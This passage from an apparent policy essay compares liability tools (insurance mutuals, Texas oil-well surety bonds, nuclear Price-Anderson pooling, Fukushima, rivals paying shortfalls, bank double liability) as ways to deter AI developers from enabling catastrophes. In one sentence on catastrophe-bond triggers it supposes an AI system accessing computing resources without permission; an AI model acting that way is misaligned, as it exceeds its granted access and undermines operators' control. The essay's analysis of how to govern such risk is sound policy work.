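The other members of a mutual might have a better reason to insist on caution. Trout argues that a catastrophe caused by one developer could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power. If an AI-enabled pandemic would reduce the other members' value by $500 billion, they would want the developer with $1 trillion to act as though $1.5 trillion were at stake. Its risk would then fall to 0.07%. The insurance payout alone could not produce nearly as large an effect,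 which would depend on the mutual's power to refuse the cover a developer needs to release its model legally.

Members would also give competitors power over their releases, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by its industry's common practices, so an insurer that covers every developer may prefer to keep those practices undemanding. Trout recognises this problem and favours strict liability partly because of it. His proposal would also create business for companies like his employer, although a mutual might compete with them.

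Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for AI businesses could leave people worse off even if it reduced accidents, because they would pay twice for the same protection. Many victims already have health insurance, and they would also pay for the businesses' liability insurance through higher prices. Lawyers and administrators also take a share, and a survey that Shavell cites found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

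This is a serious objection to broad liability for everyday injuries, but a much weaker one for catastrophes. With $20 billion of cover, the insurer of the developer with $60 billion would expect to pay out $250 million. Even if all of that duplicated insurance the victims already had, the extra cost would be small compared with the $42 billion reduction in expected harm. For the developer with $1 trillion, the expected payout would be about $20 million and the reduction in expected harm about $200 million. Both comparisons assume that premiums fall when a developer takes more care, since otherwise the insurance would not reduce expected harm.

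The pollution insurance studies Trout reviews also suggest that insurance reduces severe harm more effectively than minor harm. Coverage for rare, severe pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to have reduced the harm, while coverage for frequent, minor pollution had little benefit and sometimes made firms less careful. An inspector can examine a storage tank for corrosion, though, and the tank does not adapt to the inspection as an attacker would.

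## Texas oil wells: what a bond requirement changed

The owner of an exhausted oil well has to plug it with cement, because an open well can leak brine, oil or gas into groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a small company may prefer to go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. In 2001, Texas legislators passed a law requiring producers to guarantee the clean-up before they could operate. The law applied to thousands of firms too small to pay for the damage they could do, so it is a good test of whether judgment-proof firms become more careful when they have to put up money first.

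### How a surety bond works

Under a surety bond, a Texas producer promises the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, that it will plug its wells and clean up its pollution. A surety, usually an insurance company, guarantees that promise. If the producer breaks it, the surety pays the state up to the amount of the bond and then tries to recover the money from the producer. The insurance broker AssuredPartners, in *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, puts the usual fee at 2.5% to 3.5% of the bond each year. Most sureties also want collateral worth 50% to 100% of the bond.

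The surety loses money only if the producer neither cleans up nor reimburses the surety. The surety therefore has a reason to check a producer's finances and safety record before signing, and to refuse producers that look likely to leave without cleaning up or repaying.

Unlike insurance, a bond creates no moral hazard for harm that the firm can pay for. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $5 billion of harm, an insurer would bear the part it covered, but a surety would seek full repayment from the developer. The developer would therefore have as much reason to prevent the harm as if it had no bond.

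Texas also accepts letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay, and cash deposits, which are easy for the state to collect but involve no guarantor to screen the firm. A minimum asset rule, which Shavell compared with compulsory insurance, requires a firm to own a certain amount of assets but reserves none of them for victims. A catastrophe bond is closer to insurance. Investors put up money as collateral, and the firm pays them a high rate of interest. If a specified event such as a severe hurricane occurs, the investors lose some or all of their principal and cannot recover it from the firm.

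### The Texas rule

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the law's effects using state records on 10,489 producers. Most were tiny, with four-fifths taking in less than about $1.05 million a year and the smallest fifth less than $27,000.

Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to the rest from March 2002. A producer could post $2 for each foot of well depth, or a "blanket" bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. At first, some producers with clean records could avoid the bond by paying $1,000 a year, as the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 2020* shows. From September 2004, producers had to provide a bond, a letter of credit or cash.

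Boomhower could compare firms that had to obtain bonds at different times. Every producer had to renew its licence once a year, in a month the commission assigned, and needed a bond from its first renewal under the new rule. Some firms therefore needed one in March 2002 and others not until February 2003, although both groups sold oil at the same prices in between. Firms could not choose their month, and those with early and late renewals were similar in size.

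### Who left, and what they left behind

The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry in a year from about 11% to about 16%. The table breaks this down by producer size, counting firms with the same owners as one. Orphan wells are unplugged wells whose owner has gone, and a lease is a site that may contain several wells.

| Size of producer | Share leaving in a year, before and after the rule | Orphan wells per 100 leases among firms that left, before and after |
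|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 20.8% → 30.6% | 14.2 → 5.4 |
| Second fifth | 15.8% → 26.7% | 8.6 → 2.7 |
| Middle fifth | 9.0% → 14.4% | 6.1 → 1.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3% → 8.9% | 5.1 → 4.6 |
| Largest fifth | 4.3% → 5.7% | 2.1 → 0.5 |

The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Statewide, departing firms orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards.

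Small producers' output fell by about 5% when they had to post bonds. Boomhower found no similar fall at licence renewals in the three years before or after, so renewal was not the cause. Many leases changed hands instead of closing. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases got a new operator in the year of the change, up from the usual 9%. For the better leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and some high-cost production stopped.

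Producers also broke fewer rules on protecting water. Violations, weighted by the number of leases, fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of firms, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Large firms showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

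To check whether a national shock had caused these changes, Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana, which did not change its rules then. In this comparison, the estimated rise in departures was slightly larger, at 7.5 percentage points, and the fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51%. The other rules Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

### Was insolvency the cause?

The difference between large and small producers is the best evidence that limited liability had weakened the incentive to plug wells. Large producers could already pay to plug their wells, so the bond barely altered what they stood to lose, and they behaved much as before. Small producers changed their behaviour a good deal. Any new expense might have driven some of them out of business, but an ordinary fee would not have given the rest a reason to plug more wells.

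However, the surviving firms may have been better from the start. Firms with the worst records were the most likely to leave, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from firms becoming more careful and how much from careless firms leaving. It is also hard to attribute the fall in blowouts to small firms, because half the blowout records lacked the permit number needed to link them to a producer.

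The data also cannot separate the effect of the money at stake from the effect of screening by sureties. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from one orphan well at $120,000, mostly from polluted groundwater, and warns that the figure rests on many strong assumptions. Ten such wells would do $1.2 million of damage, 48 times the $25,000 bond that covered them. The bond would not even have paid for plugging them, since estimates of the state's average cost ran from $5,600 to $23,000 a well, or at least $56,000 for ten. A producer might therefore still have saved money by abandoning all ten and losing its bond. The rule worked anyway, which suggests that the sureties' screening mattered a lot.

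Some safe firms probably left as well. In 2003, supporters of a cheaper alternative argued that many small producers could not find a bond at a reasonable price, and that prices had risen since the September 11, 2001 attacks (House Research Organization's *HB 2020*). A surety may turn a firm away because of conditions in the bond market rather than the firm's own risk.

The rule did not solve the problem permanently. By 2025 Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones, and at least eight orphan wells had burst with brine since October 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The oil and gas lawyer McFarland notes that the legislature had last revised the bond amounts in 1991. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that producers often sell ageing wells to poorer firms. A fixed bond for AI developers would go out of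 date much faster as their models improved.

### Why an AI catastrophe is harder to bond

Boomhower concludes that rules of this kind are an important tool "in dangerous industries" (UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*). But several features of oil wells made the surety's job easy, and few of them apply to AI misuse.

Every well eventually needs plugging, and the cost depends largely on the well's depth, so Texas can set bonds by the foot. A surety can look up what similar wells cost to plug and how often similar firms failed to pay. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-enabled attacks, and the harm could be $125 billion or $10 trillion.

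A surety in Texas could also spread its risk over thousands of producers, and no blanket bond exceeded $250,000. If a few producers went bankrupt, the fees from the others would cover the loss. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a surety that guaranteed one of them for a large share of a pandemic's cost could go bankrupt itself.

The state can easily tell whether a producer has plugged a well. Under the commission's 2002 procedure, it also did not have to win a lawsuit before collecting on a bond. If a producer had not fixed a problem in time, the state would demand payment from the surety on the 121st day, and the surety then had 30 days to pay (Railroad Commission of Texas, 2002). A bond that paid only after a court held an AI developer liable for someone else's attack would be worth much less, and liability insurance has the same weakness.

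Texas required bonds to secure a duty, whereas a bond for a pandemic would cover a disaster. Legislators could copy Texas more closely by requiring bonds for developers' safety promises. Suppose a developer promised in its safety framework to make the $20 billion delay described earlier, and posted a $20 billion bond that it would forfeit if an auditor found it had released the model early. The bond would exceed the $17.5 billion fine needed to enforce the delay at a 25% chance of liability. A fine would work equally well on a developer worth $1 trillion, but the bond would also help with companies that could not pay a fine, if a surety would back them.

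### How large a bond, and whose money

If a catastrophe bankrupts the developer, the surety can't recover what it pays out, and the bond works much like insurance. Such a bond makes developers more careful only if the surety charges safer developers less or requires safeguards.

The more collateral the surety holds, the less of its own money is at risk. If the developer with $60 billion posts a $20 billion bond without collateral, and the surety's fee tracks the risk perfectly, the bond cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1.67% to 1.25%, as the same amount of insurance would. If the surety holds $10 billion of the developer's money as collateral, only the other $10 billion is the surety's own money, and the risk falls to 1.43%. With full collateral, the risk stays at 1.67%.

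A cash deposit works like a bond with full collateral. It only sets aside money the developer could already lose, unless the developer has to raise the deposit from new investors. But it does stop a firm from paying that money out to shareholders before the harm appears, which matters for a well that may produce for decades. It also puts victims ahead of other creditors. In the Anthropic bankruptcy sketched earlier, though, reserving $20 billion for victims would increase what they collected by only about $3 billion, because they would have received most of that money anyway.

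The next table shows what three sizes of bond would cost each year. The surety's fee is 3%, the middle of the range for oil wells. Cash costs 6%, assuming investors want a 10% return and the deposit earns 4%. The catastrophe bond pays 12%, in line with a proposal described below. The last two columns assume a surety bond without collateral and a fee that falls as the developer takes more care.

| Size of bond | Surety fee | Cost of cash | Catastrophe bond | Risk left by developer with $60 billion | Risk left by developer with $1 trillion |
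|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.67% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $60 million | $120 million | 1.64% | 0.0999% |
| $20 billion | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.25% | 0.098% |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion | 0.09% | 0.05% |

For the smaller developer, the $20 billion bond looks well worth its $600 million fee, because it would reduce expected harm by $42 billion. For the developer with $1 trillion, the reduction would be worth only a third of the fee.

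A $1 trillion bond would halve the larger developer's remaining risk and save $5 billion in expected harm, but the fee would be $30 billion. The surety would expect to pay out only $500 million, so nearly all the fee would pay for tying up capital. A lower fee might be possible for such a rare event, but the bond would still use almost all of the $1.1 trillion surplus that Trout reports for American property and casualty insurers.

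### A proposal for AI catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes using investors instead of sureties. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and pay them interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence.

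The interest would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so safer companies would pay less. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want 10% to 14% in return, because the risk is so uncertain. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so such a market could bring him business.

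Even $5 billion is only 1/2,000 of the harm in the running example. The reward for safety would also be small. If a developer with $100 million of cover improved its practices enough to pay 10% instead of 14%, it would save $4 million a year. By comparison, the developer with $60 billion already spends about $180 million on care.

The proposal also leaves open what event should trigger payment. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system accessing computing resources without permission, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm. Paying out once losses across the industry passed a set level would avoid disputes over whose model was responsible, but careless and careful developers would share the cost. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says no AI catastrophe bonds exist yet because there is no accepted measurable trigger. A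 trigger for biological misuse would be especially difficult, since investigators might never establish whether an attacker had used a model.

This cover would be expensive because investors would have to put up the full amount in advance, and someone would still have to set standards and audit the developers, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out. *AI Risk Bonds*, by Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), also proposes using investors to price risk, but it deals with the unpredictable behaviour of present-day systems and leaves out catastrophic threats.

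### Who would be shut out

A $20 billion bond would probably exclude a developer worth $6 billion. The annual fee would be a tenth of the company's value, and the usual collateral would be at least $10 billion, more than everything it owned. The developer could afford a $1 billion bond, but the collateral could still tie up between a twelfth and a sixth of its value.

Even rich open-weight developers might struggle to find a surety. A surety can insist that a developer fix a weakness in a model running on the developer's own computers, but the fix would not change copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The surety could therefore remain exposed to claims for as long as anyone used those copies.

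Whether a bond requirement should exclude a developer depends on how dangerous its model is. In the running example, the developer with $6 billion leaves $200 billion of expected harm. Few releases could be worth that much harm, and a bond that prevented such a release would serve its purpose. But if a start-up's model carried a one-in-100-million risk of the same $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $100,000, and requiring a $20 billion bond would destroy a useful business to prevent very little expected harm. It would therefore make more sense to base the requirement on tests of what a model can help an attacker do than on the company's size. Even then, a safe company might be unable to buy a bond. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025) reports that M&K Oil, a family firm that has drilled in Wyoming since 1974, said it had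 tried several times to buy a surety bond and failed, without knowing why.

Texas could keep unbonded producers out because a producer needs a licence and cannot move its wells to another state. A developer abroad could release an open-weight model without posting a bond, and an attacker in Texas could download it. Strict bonding might then drive small American developers out of business while leaving equally dangerous models available. The larger firms that took over production in Texas had also broken fewer rules, according to state records. Regulators have no such record for AI developers, and the largest companies may have the models that would help an attacker most.

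## Nuclear power: capped liability and pooled industry payments

A surety that guaranteed an AI developer's liability for a pandemic could go bankrupt along with the developer. Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s, when American utilities wanted to build reactors but insurers would cover only a small part of the cost of the worst possible accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability. The act now also requires every reactor operator to help pay for a serious accident anywhere in the country.

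### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. A single pool of insurance companies provides it. In 2025 the pool charged a site with one reactor an average of about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If the damages exceed $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Under the U.S. Code (2018), they can defer most or all of these payments until an accident seems likely to use up the first layer. A 5% surcharge can then bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Operators have to pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims might wait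 more than six years for the last of the money.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Operators of all 95 reactors, in equal shares | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators | $0.8 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

*Senate Report 109-99* explains that if damages exceed the cap, Congress must "thoroughly review" the accident and decide what else to do. The act does not say where any further money would come from.

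After a severe release, the operator must waive most of its legal defences, so victims have a much easier lawsuit than victims of an AI-enabled attack would. The insurance also covers incidents caused by theft or sabotage, so the operator remains responsible even when an outsider commits the crime. For smaller releases, courts disagree about whether obeying federal safety rules protects an operator. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026).

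The act does more to compensate victims than to deter accidents. Suppose a company worth $20 billion carelessly causes $16.3 billion of damage with its only reactor. Without the act, it could have to pay for all the damage, but under the act it pays about $166 million, or 1%, the same amount as the owner of a well-run reactor elsewhere. The company would also lose its reactor, which gives it a strong reason to prevent a meltdown. An AI developer would lack that incentive, because it would still have its model and data centres after the model helped someone start a pandemic.

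### Three Mile Island and the inspectors who followed

The largest test of the act came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers then had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses during the emergency, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

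No American nuclear accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, so the industry pool has never paid out. The Price-Anderson Act has a good record of paying claims quickly after a modest accident, but it has not been tested by a catastrophe.

Nine months after the meltdown, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO works. Every two years a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each plant, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant scores 4 has to explain why on the spot, and a plant that scores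 5 has to shut down.

INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors had found serious safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. The federal regulator shut the plant down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan to reopen it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is good evidence that companies in a dangerous industry can police one another, but weaker evidence that sharing liability makes them do it. Congress added the industry pool to the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, and the utilities created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident frightened the public in 1979.

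The pool's payments also look too small to explain why operators fund INPO. The American government once estimated that a reactor had a one-in-20,000 chance of a serious accident each year. At that rate, if every such accident emptied the pool, an operator with one reactor would expect to pay about $740,000 a year for accidents at the other 94. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each reactor then operating. Even if INPO's inspections had prevented every such accident, they would not have been worth that much to operators unless the operators had other reasons to fear one.

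They also had other reasons, since an accident at one plant could turn voters and regulators against all of them. Utilities pay less to insure sites that INPO grades highly, but that discount comes from a separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. No member has ever left INPO, and the mutual requires its own members either to belong to INPO or to arrange equivalent oversight.

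The commission reports that the nuclear industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns by 2010 than in the 1980s. Federal regulation continued throughout this period, so INPO may be responsible for only part of the decline. INPO's inspectors were also effective partly because a regulator that could close a plant backed them.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics of the act call the cap a subsidy, because utilities do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are, and there is little data on that. Suppose an accident at one reactor caused $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion of it above the cap. If each reactor had a one-in-20,000 chance of such an accident each year, insuring the excess at a fair price would cost $3.7 million a year per reactor, or about $350 million a year for the industry. The per-reactor cost would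 be more than three times the average premium for a single-reactor site.

At the one-in-400 rate that nuclear insurance premiums once implied, the subsidy would be about $184 million per reactor. Both rates cover all serious accidents, most of which would do much less than $90 billion of damage, so both subsidy figures are probably too high.

Repealing the cap would remove only part of the subsidy, because a utility worth $20 billion that caused $90 billion of damage would still leave $70 billion unpaid. Victims would collect only slightly more than the act already guarantees them, and they might have to wait for a bankruptcy court to distribute it. But the utility would have about 120 times as much to lose, so the cap reduces deterrence far more than it reduces compensation.

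### Fukushima: unlimited liability and a state rescue

Japanese law, by contrast, made nuclear operators strictly liable without any cap, but required them to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for each site, about $1.5 billion at the 2011 exchange rate. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima. TEPCO, which owned them and supplied electricity to Tokyo, had been worth roughly $40 billion. Damages to the public later passed $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites.

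TEPCO could not pay, and the Japanese government did not let it go bankrupt. A new state-backed fund gave the company money to compensate victims, and TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators had to pay into the fund over many years. In 2012 the government bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares. Existing shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares, and the company went on paying its bondholders.

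Unlimited liability therefore entitled Fukushima's victims to full compensation, but the state provided the money, as Congress might after an American accident with damages above the cap. If a similar accident struck three reactors at one American site, liability would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of Fukushima's damages.

The Japanese rule was still a stronger deterrent than the American one, because TEPCO's shareholders could lose the value of the whole company instead of a small assessment per reactor. But it was not strong enough to make TEPCO protect the plant in time. The company's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, and it had not built defences against one by 2011. One accident cannot show whether a larger potential loss would have led TEPCO to build them.

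Rescues create another problem if shareholders expect them. In his 2025 paper, Trout lists "charity hazard" as a distortion separate from insolvency. It means that a firm has less incentive to take care when it expects the government to bail it out. Suppose the shareholders of the developer with $1 trillion see a 50% chance of a rescue that would preserve 40% of their value. Their expected loss in a catastrophe falls from $1 trillion to $800 billion, and the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to charge careless developers more.

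A government might well rescue an AI developer if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depended on its models. But it could cancel the shareholders' shares and give new ones to victims, which would keep the models running without protecting the shareholders. Compensating victims directly does not weaken deterrence either, as long as the shareholders still lose everything. Legislators could announce these terms in advance, although investors might doubt that a later government would stick to them.

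### Trout's plan for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed a version of the nuclear system for AI. A developer would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that had built a product on its model. The law would cap the liability and require developers to insure it.

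Under exclusive liability, insurers know whose policy will pay and do not have to cover the same disaster under several policies. But it also weakens everyone else's incentive to prevent harm. If a laboratory supplier ignored obvious warning signs and sold an attacker what he needed, victims might be unable to sue the supplier, even though it could have prevented the attack more cheaply than the developer.

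Trout expects the insurers to act as inspectors. Nuclear insurers employ specialised engineers, visit plants regularly and share their findings with their customers. Because they pool their money, they avoid the competition that often discourages insurers from doing this work. Trout also hopes insurance will correct for a winner's curse, in which the developers that get furthest ahead are those that most underestimate the danger. Such a developer may ignore the uncertain prospect of a court judgment years away, but would still have to pay this year's premium.

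A cap would usually weaken deterrence, but Trout argues that insolvency caps liability anyway, so legislators can do better by setting the cap well above what developers could pay and requiring insurance up to the cap. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to more care, because he thinks developers would soon run out of useful safety measures to buy. After that, he expects them to release fewer models.

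In the running example, the effect of a cap depends heavily on the size of the company. Suppose the cap is $200 billion and insurers cover all of it, with premiums that perfectly reflect how careful each developer is. A developer with $60 billion then acts as though it had $200 billion at stake, and its risk falls from 1.67% to 0.5%. The developer with $1 trillion can now lose only a fifth as much as before, so its risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

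In 2024, a $200 billion cap exceeded the value of the leading start-ups. By November 2026, it was less than a seventh of Anthropic's value at the offer price, so it no longer met Trout's condition. A cap would have to be in the trillions to meet it, which is more than insurers could cover. Trout later estimated that they could sell at most $20 billion of coverage to one company. For the largest developers, it would be better to keep strict liability and drop the cap.

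Trout may be right that greater liability would mainly reduce the number of models released. That isn't always a loss, because a judgment-proof developer also releases models it should not.

### Friedman's plan: rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman's October 2025 plan adopts the pooled payments but not the cap. It would impose residual liability on frontier developers, so if one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. He models it on the American system of guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay the claims of a failed one.

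Each developer would pay a share of the bill based on how risky it was, which would give it a reason to become safer. A formula might use the computing power behind a company's models, the number of parameters in them (the values a model learns in training) and its revenue from AI. But these inputs mostly measure size. A developer that improved its screening of customers would owe the same as before, while one that grew would owe more even if its safeguards were excellent.

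The plan must also set when the other companies start paying. Friedman's cleanest option is exhaustion, under which they pay only after the responsible company has nothing left. He worries that this could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or leave its staff and technology to a less scrupulous buyer. He therefore considers alternatives that could make the others pay earlier: after the responsible company has paid a fixed sum, after it has paid a percentage of what it could pay, or when a public authority decides.

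Making rivals pay before the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets creates moral hazard. If the developer with $1 trillion paid only the first $500 billion and its rivals covered everything above that, its stake would halve and its risk would double to 0.2%. Friedman suggests several ways to limit this, such as treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay, or cutting it off from government grants. Loans would work if the company could eventually repay them out of profits, but not if the bill were several times the company's value.

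He also points out that moral hazard already exists, since developers that cannot pay leave their losses to the public. Under his plan, other developers would bear more of those losses, so they would have more reason to restrain a competitor as they came to see it as more reckless. This is a fair reply if they have some way to do so.

### Testing the plan on the running example

Suppose the developer with $1 trillion has four rivals that can pay $500 billion each. Together the five companies could pay $3 trillion, or 30% of the $10 trillion harm, instead of the 10% the developer could pay alone.

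With an exhaustion trigger, the responsible developer still loses $1 trillion, so its own incentive does not change. Any extra care must come from pressure by its rivals, each of which now has an expected loss of $500 million at a risk of 0.1%.

If all five could bargain freely, they would want the developer to act as though $3 trillion were at stake. It would then spend another $1.1 billion on care, and the risk would fall to 0.033%. The developer's own expected losses would fall by about $670 million, so the others would have to offer it about $430 million to cover the difference or threaten it with a larger loss. Each rival would gain $333 million, so none would pay the full $430 million alone, and each would prefer that the other three paid it.

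| Arrangement | What the decision takes into account | Care | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals pay everything above $500 billion, without pressing for care | $500 billion | $2.3 billion | 0.2% |
| Rivals pay after exhaustion, without pressing for care | $1 trillion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% |
| One rival presses successfully | $1.5 trillion | $3.4 billion | 0.067% |
| All four rivals press successfully | $3 trillion | $4.1 billion | 0.033% |
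| Efficient | $10 trillion | $5.3 billion | 0.01% |

Friedman's formula for dividing the bill makes no difference in this case. The responsible developer leaves $9 trillion unpaid and its rivals have only $2 trillion between them, so each rival loses everything.

The plan could do much more when a small company might cause a smaller disaster. A start-up worth $6 billion has no reason to spend anything on preventing an infrastructure attack that would cause $125 billion of harm. The five larger companies could easily pay the remaining $119 billion. If they could dictate the start-up's precautions, it would take the efficient amount of care, and the risk would fall from 2% to 0.8%.

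Friedman acknowledges that all of this assumes courts hold the responsible developer liable. If they did so only a quarter of the time, the risk under full cooperation would be 0.13% instead of 0.033%. Like insurers, the rivals would gain from helping the defendant win, for example by lending it expert witnesses.

### Can rivals see one another's safeguards?

Rivals need to know how good each other's safeguards are before they can press for better ones, and they can test part of this from outside. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in 2025. The models were already public, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release.

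A rival can check whether a developer's public model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, but cannot see from outside how the developer screens customers, how quickly it notices a suspicious account or how well it protects the model from theft. Those safeguards matter a good deal against an attacker who tries many accounts and many ways of asking. INPO's inspectors see far more of a plant's daily work, and the plant changes little between visits, whereas an AI developer can change its model and filters within weeks.

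Developers may also refuse to let competitors inspect their systems. The Oil & Gas Journal raised this objection to an INPO for offshore drilling. It argued that oil companies would reasonably fear exposing proprietary information, and that collective action by their executives would raise antitrust concerns that are less serious for regulated utilities. AI developers resemble oil companies here because revealing how their filters work might help a competitor catch up, whereas a utility loses few customers when a distant plant improves.

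An intermediary could reduce the problem. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement, although Felstead notes that it has published few details. A mutual insurer might go further by inspecting every member and telling the others only the result. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* compares this to the mutuals that large American law firms have formed despite competing for the same clients.

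### Antitrust law and the motive to delay a competitor

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would probably pass this test, but he would write an explicit antitrust exemption into the law that created residual liability.

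His optimism is reasonable for joint testing and for sharing reports of failed attacks. Felstead is more worried about agreements to pause. A company does not break the law by stopping work on its own or to obey a legal requirement. But if developers sign a contract to stop whenever one model fails a safety test, a court could treat the contract as an illegal limit on output. An independent auditor who applied objective tests to everyone might help the developers argue for the rule of reason.

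Even that rule may not help much, because it weighs effects on competition, not on public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. An exemption in the statute would settle the matter, whereas a promise from federal officials not to sue would still let private companies bring antitrust cases.

The exemption would have to be narrow. The delay described earlier would cost $20 billion and save the five companies $30 billion in expected losses, so together they would want it. But if $15 billion of that cost came from sales that moved to rivals, the rivals would profit from a delay even if the safeguards were already good. A rule that let companies force one another to wait would therefore encourage false alarms. It would be safer to let rivals report a weakness and let an auditor or regulator with nothing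 to gain from the lost sales decide whether to require a delay.

### What the rivals would be worth afterwards

The $3 trillion figure is probably too high. It assumes that four of the five companies keep their value after a catastrophe, but customers and governments might turn against every frontier model. If those four lost half their value before paying anything, the fund would shrink to $2 trillion, or 20% of the harm. Victims would collect less than that in cash, because the four companies would be trying to raise enormous sums from the same frightened investors.

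A shared collapse changes the incentives. If rivals would lose $250 billion each from the scandal alone, they already have a combined $1 trillion at stake in the developer's safety without any new law. Free bargaining would then bring the risk down to 0.05%, and residual liability would lower it only a little further, to 0.033%. Developers have not visibly pressured one another in this way, which suggests that a lack of money at stake is not the main obstacle.

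Japan's government would not let one electricity company fail, which also makes it doubtful that a government would let every leading AI developer fail in the same month. If rivals thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the state would collect, a $2 trillion liability would worry them no more than a certain liability of $400 billion.

Price-Anderson avoids this by limiting what each operator pays in a year. An AI version could cap each of the four rivals' liability at $100 billion, payable at $10 billion a year for ten years. The companies could survive this, so the government would have less reason to excuse them. If pressure from all four succeeded, the risk would fall to about 0.07%. Victims would have $1.4 trillion to claim against, or 14% of their losses.

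## Bank shareholders: making owners pay more than they invested

When a developer runs out of money, its shareholders may still have plenty, but limited liability protects that money. Most American bank shareholders had less protection before the 1930s. Under a rule called double liability, they lost their investment if their bank failed and could then owe the same amount again. Some states did not have this rule, so historians can compare banks whose owners faced double liability with similar banks whose owners did not.

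### How double liability worked

Congress applied double liability to national banks in 1864, after many states had imposed it on the banks they chartered. A shareholder of a failed bank owed its creditors up to the par value of the shares, the face value set when they were issued. Someone who held shares with a par value of $1,000 could owe up to $1,000 beyond whatever they had paid for them.

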